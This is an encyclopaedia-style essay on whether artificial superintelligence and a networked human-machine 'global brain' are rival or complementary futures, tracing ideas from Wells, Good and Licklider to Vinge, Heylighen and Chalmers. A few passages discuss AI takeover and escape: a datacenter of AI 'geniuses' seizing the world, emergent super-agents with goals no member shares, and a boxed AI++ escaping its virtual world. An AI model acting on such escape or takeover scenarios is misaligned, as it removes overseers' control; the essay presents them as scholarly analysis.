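# Superintelligence and networked collective intelligence: rival or complementary futures

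## What the two hypotheses claim and how they could conflict

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, however it is built. Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems better than its members could separately. Since the 1930s, writers have used these ideas to describe two versions of what might come after human intelligence as we know it. In one, an artificial system outthinks humanity. In the other, networked people and machines form an intelligence that none of them has alone, often called the global brain. Whether these futures are rival or compatible depends a good deal on what each includes and on what kind of rivalry is meant.

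### The terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. It could be a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Faster communication might remove that practical limit, but the objection that a group is not an intellect is conceptual, so a reader who accepts it will never count a network of people as superintelligent, whatever the network achieves. Bostrom later softened his position, and in 2014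 he listed a collective form of superintelligence alongside a fast form and a qualitatively better one.

For collective intelligence there is a formal definition in *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and can use tools and contact other systems). Let *f*ᵢ(*x*) stand for what member *i* produces alone on problem *x*, and let *g* stand for what the group produces when its *n* members interact under some structure *I*, which fixes who can read and answer whom. With both scored on the same scale, the group shows collective intelligence when

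*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max *f*ᵢ(*x*)

In the strict sense, collective intelligence requires a group to outperform its best member. *Superminds Test* also requires that nobody set a hierarchy or protocol beforehand, which would exclude most companies. The term is ordinarily used more loosely.

Superintelligence is a level of performance measured against human ability, whereas collective intelligence is a group's gain over its own members. That gain can be small, as when three schoolchildren together solve a puzzle that none of them could solve alone. Collective intelligence competes with artificial superintelligence only when somebody claims that a group will reach a superintelligent level of performance.

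Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, described the global brain in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000) as the intelligent network that all people form together with their computers and communication links, which no person, organisation or computer controls. In his view, artificial intelligence aims to build an independently intelligent system, while global brain research tries to strengthen the intelligence that people already have, individually and together. His later review, *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), calls the phrase a metaphor but still describes the network as having no controller. Last (2020), in *Global Brain*, uses a stronger term, treating the network as a distributed, self-organising superintelligence.

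### The two hypotheses

The single-system hypothesis is that superintelligence will first appear in one artificial system under unified direction. In its best-known form, engineers build a machine good enough at AI research to design a better version of itself. That version designs a still better one in less time, and the repeated cycle produces a rapid growth in capability called an intelligence explosion. The network hypothesis is that superintelligence will first appear in a distributed network of people and machines.

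Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue for something close to the network hypothesis in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They call the idea of one titanic mind "almost certainly wrong" and expect an intelligence explosion to start from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and later trillions, of AI agents. They argue mainly from precedent. Language, writing, law and bureaucracy each raised what humans could do without improving the individual brain; a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the wider economy. But these precedents all date from a time when nobody could copy or enlarge a mind, so they are a poor guide to what happens once engineers can do both. Evans and colleagues also grant that most of the minds in their network will be non-biological, which leaves open how much the people in it will contribute.

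### Three questions inside "one mind or a network"

Disputes between the two camps tend to combine questions about how many units there are, how much of the work people do, and how unified the goals are. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

The number of units depends on whether one counts running copies, trained models or the companies that own them. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, and they set their threshold above large groups of human experts partly to avoid drawing a line between individuals and collectives. Communication also matters, because agents that never read one another's outputs are, as *Superminds Test* points out, equivalent to the same number of separate agents. Evans and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate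 steps before they answer, generate debates among several distinct perspectives, and therefore treat even one model as a small society. If internal debate is enough to make something a collective, hardly any intelligence is single and the count is no longer informative.

A fairly direct way to test how much people contribute is to remove them and see how far performance falls. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence in this way, as a system that performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They decide against it because the bar would be higher than they want, and because readers might conclude that people had become obsolete, when people would still be needed to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile. A person can contribute by choosing what to think about while doing little of the thinking.

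*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when it makes sense to view a group as a single agent with its own goals, as people do when they talk about what a country wants or what strategy a company is pursuing. This matters for safety because several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose goals differ from those of every member. Heylighen's global brain is very different. He compared it to a market, which serves whatever its users want, so that one listener finds more early jazz and another more baroque music. The number of units doesn't distinguish the two cases, since an army has many units but can have a single objective.

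Crossing the number of units with the human share of the work gives a simple grid.

| | People do much of the thinking | People do little or none of it |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | One person working closely with one AI system | The self-improving machine of the single-system hypothesis |
| Many units | Human-AI collectives, with the global brain as the largest | AI collectives |

The two hypotheses look like the only options because they differ both on whether intelligence is distributed and on whether it includes people. An AI collective, a group of artificial agents that works with little or no human contribution, is distributed like networked collective intelligence but contains no people, like superintelligence. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues for such groups, made up of agents with varied approaches. For some long problems, the agents would be organized like a research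 laboratory under a manager. The groups' debates would leave a transcript that a person can read.

Suppose superintelligence first appears in a group of AI agents that includes no people. The network hypothesis is then false, because it requires people to be part of the network. The single-system hypothesis is true only if the group counts as one system under unified direction. That is plausible if a single developer's agents follow one plan, but quite implausible if the agents belong to rival owners and bargain with each other, in which case both hypotheses fail. Evidence against one hypothesis is therefore not automatically evidence for the other. For example, an experiment in which ten language models outperform one is evidence against superintelligence first appearing in a solitary machine, but it gives no reason to think that people will matter.

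### Four kinds of conflict

"Are the two futures compatible?" can mean at least four things, and a yes to one does not carry over to the rest.

Someone may hold that only one of the two kinds of system is possible. Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded groups of people, and Evans and colleagues come close to the reverse position when they warn against policies "aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist", by which they mean the monolithic machine. The two hypotheses are compatible in this sense if both kinds of system could exist at some time, even if not together. This condition is easy to meet, but it could still fail. A report by Phil Trammell, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026), raises the possibility that progress could stall even with millions of virtual researchers, because of limits on dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. Such a limit would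 constrain both an AI collective and a network of people, giving the single fast machine a relative advantage.

The two hypotheses conflict over order. Under each, a different form of superintelligence arrives first, so barring a tie, at most one hypothesis is true. The futures they describe are still compatible in the sense that one could follow the other. A network of people and machines might reach superintelligence and then build the single system, or the single system might come first and end up as one very capable member of a larger network. Heylighen likened the Singularity of the writer Vernor Vinge, in which an AI creates a still more intelligent one, to a global brain that has become able to improve its own thinking.

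The more serious possibility is that one future prevents the other. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and judges that it would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to. He also worries that a dictator or rogue company could use such a system to dominate everyone else. Either outcome would end a network that nobody controls. The network could also prevent a single system from taking over. Evans and colleagues want AI systems in different branches of government and in private firms to audit one another, so that no concentration of intelligence regulates itself. If that arrangement held, it would keep any one system from gaining unified control. The two futures are therefore compatible only if both can persist at the same time.

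Heylighen thought the fear of replacement was groundless. He argued that evolution keeps its tested components and builds on them, so something plus a brain will always be greater than that thing alone. This assumes that adding a person never makes a system worse. If people slow down a much faster system, or overrule it when it is right, the combination can be less capable than the system alone. And even if the combination is more capable in the end, a rival could seize control before then.

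Finally, a society may have to choose which of the two to build, since chips, money and researchers are limited and laws can favour one design over another. The futures are compatible in this sense if pursuing one neither deprives the other of resources nor leads to laws against it. Evans and colleagues ask for as much effort on institutions for AI agents as on the agents themselves, which would divide the effort without abandoning either part. Heylighen doubted that society could choose whether to build the network. He thought groups that join an emerging global brain gain such an advantage that the rest have to follow, whether or not anyone planned it. If he was right, society can only decide whether to build the single system as well.

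### A million copies in a data centre

Suppose a company runs a million copies of one model in a data centre. A few hundred employees direct the copies, and the model learned from the writing of millions of people. This could be described as either a single system or a network.

The case is close to Amodei's. He expects that the computing resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, working on separate tasks or together. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, has a leading company running about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027 on 6 per cent of its computing power, at 50 times human thinking speed. A million is not a large number by current estimates. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the hardware produced over the next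 two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Epoch AI gives the range as 33 to 171 million at once, based on memory chips shipped through 2027, so a million copies would be 0.6 to 3 per cent of the total. These figures estimate how many agents the hardware could run, not whether a million of them could work together usefully.

The data centre holds one unit if we count models or owners, and a million if we count running copies. How the copies use each other's work is a better guide to whether they form a collective than how many there are. If each copy serves a different customer and reads nothing the others write, they are a million separate workers. Having them all attempt the same problem and keeping the best answer does not change this under the formula in *Superminds Test*, because the group then only equals its best member on that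 problem. The copies become a collective when they divide a problem, correct each other and combine the results.

A million copies of an AI running at 50 times human speed do as much thinking in an hour as 50 million people, so 300 employees do very little of the work, adding about six parts in a million. Their contribution is to direct the work, and they may provide nearly all of that direction.

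The millions of people whose writing trained the model are harder to classify. Evans and colleagues describe a language model as built from the accumulated output of human social thought, and on their view the system in the data centre already includes a great many people. But these people contributed before the system ran, and they receive no messages from it and cannot change its answers. Heylighen wrote that the global brain would cease to exist if people decided to stop using the network, whereas the copies of the model would keep running if all these people stopped writing. Training data therefore makes the system a product of collective human intelligence, but not a human-AI collective.

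The description doesn't settle what goals the copies would have. Copies of one model share their training and, in this example, their managers, which makes a single set of goals more likely. But the managers may rent the copies out to thousands of clients who want different things or, as Amodei suggests, fine-tune some groups of copies for special tasks. He also says the motivations of such "geniuses" could be anything from completely obedient to alien. And if *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* is right about super-agents, the group as a whole might come to pursue a goal that neither the employees nor any single copy had.

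The million copies are therefore best classified as an AI collective. They count for the single-system hypothesis if they work together on goals that the employees set, but they do not count for the network hypothesis. That could change if the company replaced its few hundred directors with a hundred million users who posed the problems, supplied facts the model lacked and rejected its bad answers. If the results got much worse without those users, the copies would be part of a human-AI collective.

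## From the world encyclopaedia to the Singularity, 1938 to 1993

The idea of networked collective intelligence is older than the electronic computer. In *World Brain* (1938), a book of lectures and papers, the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that would gather specialists' knowledge and make it available to everyone. The idea of a superintelligent machine took its lasting form in the 1960s, at about the same time as a third idea, that computers should extend people's thinking. In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed all three as routes to the same event, the Singularity.

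### Wells and the encyclopaedia

Wells thought the world was failing to use the knowledge it already had, and he proposed an editorial organisation to remedy this. A society of promoters would start with a bibliography of the best writing in every field, perhaps ten or twenty thousand items. Permanent boards, one for each department of knowledge and one over them all, would select and condense this material, adding little original writing. Their staff would correspond with every university and research institute and keep revising a standard set of twenty to forty volumes for libraries, schools and newspaper offices. Microfilm would make it easy to keep duplicates in Peru, China, Iceland or Central Africa, so no single disaster could destroy the collection.

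People do all the thinking in this design, and machines only copy, store and project pages. Specialists contribute most, since they supply the research and could object to how the encyclopaedia presented their subjects. Ordinary citizens mostly read. Wells's reason for relying on specialists is an early argument about what makes a group intelligent. He thought twelve clerks would probably do as well as twelve scientists in a burning hotel. But a hundred clerks would have little more to tell you than one, because they all know much the same things, whereas each extra specialist's knowledge fits into the others' like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle.

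The boards and their correspondence are a mechanism that somebody could have set up in 1938, but the brain is a metaphor. Wells compared the universities to ganglia, the clusters of nerve cells outside the brain, and the encyclopaedia to the cerebral cortex that would coordinate them. But a cortex also controls a body, and Wells never explained how a set of volumes would control a government. He hoped that a better-informed public would be harder to mislead, but conceded that the encyclopaedia would not solve any of the world's problems by itself.

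Wells also wanted more central direction than later writers on the global brain. His organisation could be spread over many places, but it would "centralise mentally but perhaps not physically". Heylighen, whose global brain has no controller, argues in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* that encyclopaedists like Wells relied too much on planning and underrated how hard it is to unify something as changeable as the world's knowledge. His best evidence is Wikipedia, where volunteers rather than boards of authorities had written over three million English articles by 2010. But he thought Wikipedia was close to a world memory and still far from an active brain.

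### The noosphere, the superbeing and Metaman

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, expected much more than an exchange of knowledge. Heylighen's review summarises his "law of complexity-consciousness", which holds that evolution produces more consciousness as it connects more parts. In this account, the human brain is the most connected system biology has made so far, and the next step is the noosphere, a global network of thoughts and communication in which human minds would unite. In 1947 Teilhard wrote that it was becoming a little more impossible every day to act or think other than collectively.

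In the noosphere, the whole layer of connected minds thinks, and each person contributes a consciousness and its links to others. Anyone could check that those links were growing, since trade and communication were tying people together. The idea that many connected minds would become one larger mind is an analogy with the brain, and for Teilhard it was also a religious hope. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* points out that the analogy does not explain how or why a new level of mind would emerge.

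Later writers tried to fill the gap with a numerical comparison. Peter Russell, the British physicist who coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982, and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress noted that a brain has about ten billion neurons and that the earth would soon have about ten billion people. Heylighen replied that the consensus figure for neurons had since risen to about a hundred billion. The argument would be weak even if the numbers matched, because neurons form a brain only when they are wired together in the right way.

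Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, came closer to describing a mechanism. His book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), whose title pays tribute to Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, describes evolution as a series of metasystem transitions, in which separate systems join under a new, higher level of control, as single cells did when they formed organisms. Turchin predicted that people would similarly become parts of a global superbeing, with their nervous systems connected directly to one another. Each person would contribute the workings of a brain to the superbeing's thinking, far more than the articles people would have written for Wells's editors.

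The transition is a real pattern in the history of life, so Turchin's theory rests on more than a resemblance. But the prediction that humanity will go through one still relies on an analogy with cells. Heylighen reports a general consensus that such transitions are rare, because the new whole needs some way to stop free riders, members who take the benefits of cooperation and contribute nothing. He adds that neither Turchin nor the other global-brain researchers of the time had tackled that problem.

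The biologist Gregory Stock gave the idea its most popular form in *Metaman* (1993). Metaman is humanity and its technology, regarded as one organism. People are its cells and contribute by doing their own work and communicating with others. Libraries serve as its memory, and railways and communication networks grow through it as arteries and nerves grow through an embryo. The networks exist and coordinate people, but the organs are metaphors. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer had also compared societies to organisms, but he thought the comparison failed for the mind, because an animal concentrates feeling and thought in one part of its body, while every member of a society feels and thinks. Stock could point to a worldwide information network that Spencer had never imagined. That network carries thoughts between people very efficiently, but this does not show that anything other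 than the people is thinking them.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good developed the idea of machine superintelligence in two papers. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that machines capable of designing their own successors would arrive in 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) opened by stating that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He now thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one, but his argument does not depend on them. It has the following steps.

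1. Engineers will be able to build a machine with ordinary human intelligence.
2. If they can do that, they can probably build an ultraintelligent machine for about twice the money.
3. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
4. Designing machines is one of those activities.
5. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again.

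Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's claim about cost was a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely human machine would be a bad investment, but thought Bowden had missed what a slightly more expensive one could do. His reasons were weak. In the 1962 paper he argued that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby and had spent only the last million of them on human forms, so the hard part was to match a small lizard. A machine equal to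 a baby would then cost many times more, and one equal to a baby Newton only a small percentage on top of that. This assumes that intelligence keeps rising as a brain gets bigger. Good acknowledged in a note that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, "just as business organisations and countries can be too large", but he thought there were better explanations for why people are not cleverer than they are.

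The word "unquestionably" is too strong for the last step. A better designer produces an explosion only if each new machine improves design ability enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next improvement. Otherwise, progress levels off. The philosopher David Chalmers later made this premise explicit.

Good's argument has another gap, which bears more directly on the network idea. He compared his machine with any one person, but teams build computers, using tools made by other teams. A machine could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still take longer to design its successor than a company with ten thousand engineers. For the explosion to follow, the machine must outperform the whole group, or there must be enough copies of it to do the group's work. In the second case, the explosion would start in an AI collective.

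In 1962 I. J. Good expected machines to communicate with one another so as to act as a single machine, which would give them an advantage over human committees, with their "slow medium of speech". If the communication was tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He imagined an American machine and a Russian one meeting at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and deciding to connect to each other. He thought this was a possible route to world government and wanted the United Nations to control the result. The idea of machine superintelligence therefore included a network of machines, without people, almost from the beginning.

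Good was less sure whether the result would be worth having. In 1965 he cited an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, though "the sign is uncertain". He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also make people redundant.

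### Machines that extend people

Until the ultraintelligent machine was built, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in a very close partnership. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had already described how such a partnership might work in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He took the word symbiosis from biology, where a fig tree needs an insect to pollinate it and the insect needs the tree for food.

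In Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They also handle situations so improbable that nobody has written a program for them. The computer turns hypotheses into models, tests the models against data, runs simulations, plots graphs and does the other clerical work between decisions. Licklider wanted the computer to help while a person was still finding out what the question was, whereas the usual practice at the time was to work out a problem completely before giving it to the machine.

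Licklider's evidence came from observing his own work in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of speech intelligibility measurements into a comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to see the answer. He also found that he often chose what to attempt according to how much clerical work it involved. He studied only himself, and said he hoped he was not typical. If the figure is about right, a computer that did all the preparation instantly would let a researcher work between six and seven times as fast. To speed the work up further, a computer would have to take over some of the remaining 15 per cent, which Licklider had reserved for people.

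Licklider wrote that symbiosis between people and computers was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", and he was willing to concede the distant future of thinking "to machines alone". He expected a fairly long interim first, in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He also qualified his statement that people would set the goals with "at least in the early years".

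The division of labour depends on a stable boundary between routine work and insight, and Good gave reason to doubt that one exists. He agreed that people had more imagination than computers, but observed that many chess ideas that take imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. Each time someone finds the routine behind an insight, the computer's share of the work can grow. Licklider had already seen a possible result in some large control systems of the 1950s, where the remaining operators mainly did whatever the designers had failed to automate. He called these systems semi-automatic rather than symbiotic, because the people were there to help the machine.

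Most of Licklider's paper concerns one person and one computer, but it also describes a network. A large computer was too fast and too expensive for a single user, so many people would have to share it. Licklider pictured a "thinking center" within ten or fifteen years that combined a library with a shared computer, and then many such centres connected by wide-band lines to each other and by further lines to individual users. The network was meant to divide the cost among its users, and he did not suggest that the network itself would think.

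Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, went further into how to improve the human side. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report to the Air Force, Engelbart (1962) studied the system made up of a person and the tools, concepts and methods he uses. He argued that a person can affect the world only through limited motor channels and learn about it only through limited senses, so what he achieves depends heavily on how well the rest of the system uses those channels. On this view, a better notation or a better way of organising notes can increase intelligence just as a faster computer can. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, the version published the following year, gives the motive for the work, which was that the complexity of human problems was growing even faster than population and output.

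*Historic Firsts*, a page from the institute that carries on Engelbart's work, traces his plan back to 1951, when he imagined people at display screens moving through a vast space of information. He soon pictured them sharing a computer with others at their own consoles and collaborating more closely than had ever been possible. Unlike Teilhard, he later built much of what he imagined, including the mouse and an early working hypertext system, and he came to speak of raising an organisation's "collective IQ". In his work, the idea of extending individuals became the idea of networked collective intelligence.

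### Vinge's four routes

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this the Singularity because existing models of the future would fail beyond it. It might come about through computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, or biological improvements to the human intellect. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

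Vinge adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but dropped the requirement that the first designer be a machine. In his account, any greater-than-human intelligence could start the explosion, including a sufficiently intelligent network of people.

Vinge grouped the network and interface routes together as "Intelligence Amplification" and contrasted them with AI. He thought this approach was probably much easier, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Several of his proposed projects continued Licklider's and Engelbart's work, such as letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments and using local networks to make teams more effective than their members. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest and might bring on the Singularity first. As evidence, he suggested that computer systems of the day would collapse under their own complexity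 if administrators could not get help from the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. This is a good example of collective intelligence as usually understood, but it is very weak evidence that a network could wake up, and Vinge proposed no mechanism for that.

Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying people was clearly safer than building AI, but he could not. Amplified individuals could become a sinister elite. Humans also carry aggression that evolved over millions of years, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign. Even an Internet that woke up along with the whole of humanity could look like a nightmare.

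These early writings hardly ever treated the network and the machine as rivals. Wells's opponents were dictators and national governments. He saw social collapse as the only alternative to his encyclopaedia, followed either by human extinction or by "a new, more powerful type of man". The second possibility does set a network of ordinary people against a superior successor, although the successor is biological. Licklider and Good expected the partnership between people and computers to come first and the machine to follow. Good even expected that, by about 1980, impressive feats by people and computers working together would attract large grants for further development, which would help fund the partnership's replacement. Vinge wanted AI research to keep its funding and expected each approach to produce results that the other could use.

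One of Vinge's arguments points towards a more serious conflict, though he used it for another purpose. He argued that laws against superhuman machines would fail, because every advance in automation gives such a large economic or military advantage that somebody will adopt it. The same pressure would give the owners of a network that included people a strong reason to remove those people if they held the network back. In 1993 nobody had systems capable enough to test whether people do hold such a network back.

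When Vinge lectured on group minds in 2012, he had added a fifth route to his list, very finely distributed networks of small devices. He described all five as developing at the same time and affecting one another, and he then considered the combination of computer networks and humanity the most obviously successful. He classified group minds by size, from two members to seven billion, and by who ran them, which could be the members, a charismatic leader, a company or another group mind. He expected real-time computer support to make the general public the most powerful intellectual force of 2013 to 2019, but this forecast is too vague to test. He was hopeful about very large groups with broad aims, except for a nationalistic group mind in a large country, cut off from the rest of the network with its government's encouragement. He thought such a group might take that government's policies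 much further than the government had intended.

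## The global brain as a rival to artificial superintelligence, 1995 to 2020

Writers who imagined a global brain before the web existed had mostly relied on a comparison with neurons or cells. Heylighen wanted something a programmer could build. In January 1995, his *From World-Wide Web to Super-Brain* likened the links between web pages to the associations between concepts in human memory. Over the next few years, he and his colleagues turned this analogy into working rules. By 2012 he was arguing that superhuman intelligence could emerge only in such a network, which made the global brain a rival to the self-improving machine that Good described in 1965.

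### A web that learns from its users

In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen complained that none of the proposals he had read was clear about how an intelligent network would learn, think, solve problems or discover new concepts. Heylighen and Bollen (1996) started with learning in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*. People made every link on the web by hand, and no individual could grasp a network of millions of documents, so the result was a labyrinth. Their remedy was based on Hebb's rule in neuroscience, by which connections between neurons that are often active together get stronger. A link would gain strength when many users followed it and lose strength when hardly anyone did. If a reader went from page A to page B to page C, the software would also consider a direct link from A to C and a return link from B to A, but would show them to readers only once they had gained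 enough strength.

The software only has to record what happens within two steps of a page, but the effects can reach much further. Once A links to C, a reader who continues from C to D creates a candidate link from A to D.

Heylighen and Bollen tested the rules on a small web of words. They began with random links and let users choose which to follow. The web organised itself into a semantic network, in which words with related meanings are linked. This is good evidence that many small choices can produce an order that nobody planned. But the users already knew which words were related, and one fluent speaker could probably have drawn much the same network by hand. The experiment did not test whether the network could produce knowledge that none of its users had.

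For thinking, they proposed spreading activation, an existing method of information retrieval. Each page starts with a score for its relevance to a question and passes activation along its links. If *a*ᵢ is the activation of page *i* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from *i* to *j*, page *j* receives

*a*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ

The process repeats until it finds a good enough answer or the activation runs low. Their example is a search about a dog that keeps licking a mirror. Suppose no document mentions this habit, but one describes animals that like to touch glass. A keyword search would miss it. In the network, activation spreads from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass". If those links have strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and each of the three broader concepts links to the document with a strength of 0.5, the document receives an activation of 0.40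 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.95. A document linked only to "animal", at the same strength, receives 0.40. Small programs called software agents would run such searches across the whole web, copying themselves wherever the path divided.

The most ambitious part of the design was for the web to discover new knowledge. If most of the recorded dogs that licked mirrors also had a certain nervous disease, the web might infer that licking mirrors was a symptom, even though nobody had entered that rule. Heylighen and Bollen named several techniques for finding such patterns, including genetic algorithms and statistical analysis, but conceded that nobody had yet integrated them.

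Users' clicks would train the links, and when the web detected a gap or a contradiction, it would send a question to the person most likely to understand the problem. Heylighen and Bollen thought this removed an obstacle that had held up artificial intelligence for forty years, the enormous number of common-sense facts that a program needs. AI researchers had to write those facts down, whereas millions of users would add them to the network as they used it. This was an advantage in 1996, but it would last only until a separate machine could learn the same facts by reading what the users had written.

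A shared memory does not give its users shared goals, and Heylighen and Bollen left this problem open. They thought knowledge was easy to pool because it keeps its value when people share it, but this is not true of land or money. They hoped the network would encourage ideologies that crossed national borders, but admitted that prediction was impossible at that stage. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) later proposed the market as society's distributed control system. A market coordinates people who disagree, but it gives more weight to those with more to spend.

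### Traces left for others

Heylighen's other mechanism was stigmergy. He explained it to Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), in a 2011 interview for H+ Magazine. In stigmergy, one person's activity leaves a trace on a shared site that prompts someone else to add to it. For example, a Wikipedia reader can see what a half-finished article lacks and add it without contacting the previous author or taking instructions from an editor.

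Link strengthening also works through traces, but users leave them without meaning to. Heylighen compared editing a wiki to conscious reflection in the brain, and recommendation systems, such as those that suggest books on Amazon or videos on YouTube, to the unconscious strengthening of connections. An encyclopaedia needs people who will write for nothing, but a recommendation system learns from everyone who uses it, including people with no wish to help. This makes it less vulnerable to free riders, a problem that had troubled theories of society as an organism.

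Heylighen's forecasts had mixed success. By his own account, in 1996 he more or less predicted recommendation systems and permanent mobile access, but missed wikis, which seemed obvious in hindsight. He also expected a semantic web, in which labelled links would let programs draw logical inferences, but it had had little impact by 2011. Goertzel blamed this on the lack of immediate reward for labelling pages. Heylighen partly agreed, but added that crisp logical categories fit the world badly. For example, a list of professions is out of date almost as soon as it is finished.

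Heylighen also regarded the secrecy of Google's and Amazon's ranking methods as a major obstacle to a true global brain. Outsiders could not detect self-serving manipulation or improve the methods. He suspected that YouTube's recommendations could be much better, but had no way to show it. Companies therefore largely controlled the parts of the web that most resembled a learning brain in his sense, although he defined the global brain as having no controller.

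### From AI to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He distinguished three levels of machine:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

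Chalmers argued that people would build AI within centuries, that AI+ would follow within decades, and AI++ within decades after that. Each step could fail because of "defeaters", such as a war, a loss of interest or a ban. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

Chalmers based his case for the arrival of AI on the claims that engineers could eventually simulate a brain and that deliberate design should be able to match what blind evolution had achieved. The step to AI+ requires a method that people can extend. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is hard to extend to produce greater intelligence, while a learning algorithm can usually be improved. For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers also assumed the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence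 always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

He also gave a version that does not need a single scale of intelligence. Let *G* measure some particular ability, such as programming, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest level of *G* in any system that *x* can create. People can start the process if *G*′ is greater than *G* for them, meaning that they can build a better programmer than themselves. It continues if a system that is *k* times better at *G* is always at least *k* times better at creating systems with *G*. Call the first machine's advantage over its human designers δ, so that δ = 1.1 means 10 per cent better. Then the *n*th generation satisfies

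*G*(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ *G*(human)

If programming ability improves by 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. Other traits would not necessarily improve with it. Chalmers thought a link with scientific ability more plausible than a link with happiness.

This version helps answer Heylighen's objection, in the 2011 interview, that it is hopeless to rank minds as different as a global brain and a human on one scale. A hedgehog and a magpie can each solve problems that the other cannot, so usually neither is more intelligent. If he was right, nobody can say in general whether a network or a machine became superintelligent first. One can still compare them on programming or medical research, and a machine that leads in designing other machines might not need to lead in much else.

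Although Chalmers focused on machines, he counted a brain with sufficiently good technological extensions as AI+, so a person or even a group closely tied to computers could begin an intelligence explosion. But he expected biology to limit such a system's speed and perhaps its intelligence. He thought enhancement that kept a biological core would be "at best a first stage", after which systems without brains would surpass it.

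### A brain in a vat

Heylighen replied in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. The title refers to the philosophers' story of a brain that lives in a tank and receives artificial signals instead of experience. His reply had four steps:

1. Intelligence needs rich interaction with the world.
2. Engineers cannot put values into a machine by decree, because values also develop through such interaction.
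3. A closed system that keeps improving itself will converge on a limit instead of exploding.
4. Every advance that helps a stand-alone machine also helps the network, which has people and their experience as well.

The image of the vat fits only part of Chalmers's proposal. He had suggested creating early systems in virtual worlds as a safety measure, so that people could watch them before letting them act in the real world. He called a perfectly sealed world an unattainable ideal, since a machine that nobody could observe would be useless, and AI++ would almost certainly escape if it wanted to. He agreed that an explosion inside a virtual world might be limited, but his reason was a shortage of computing power.

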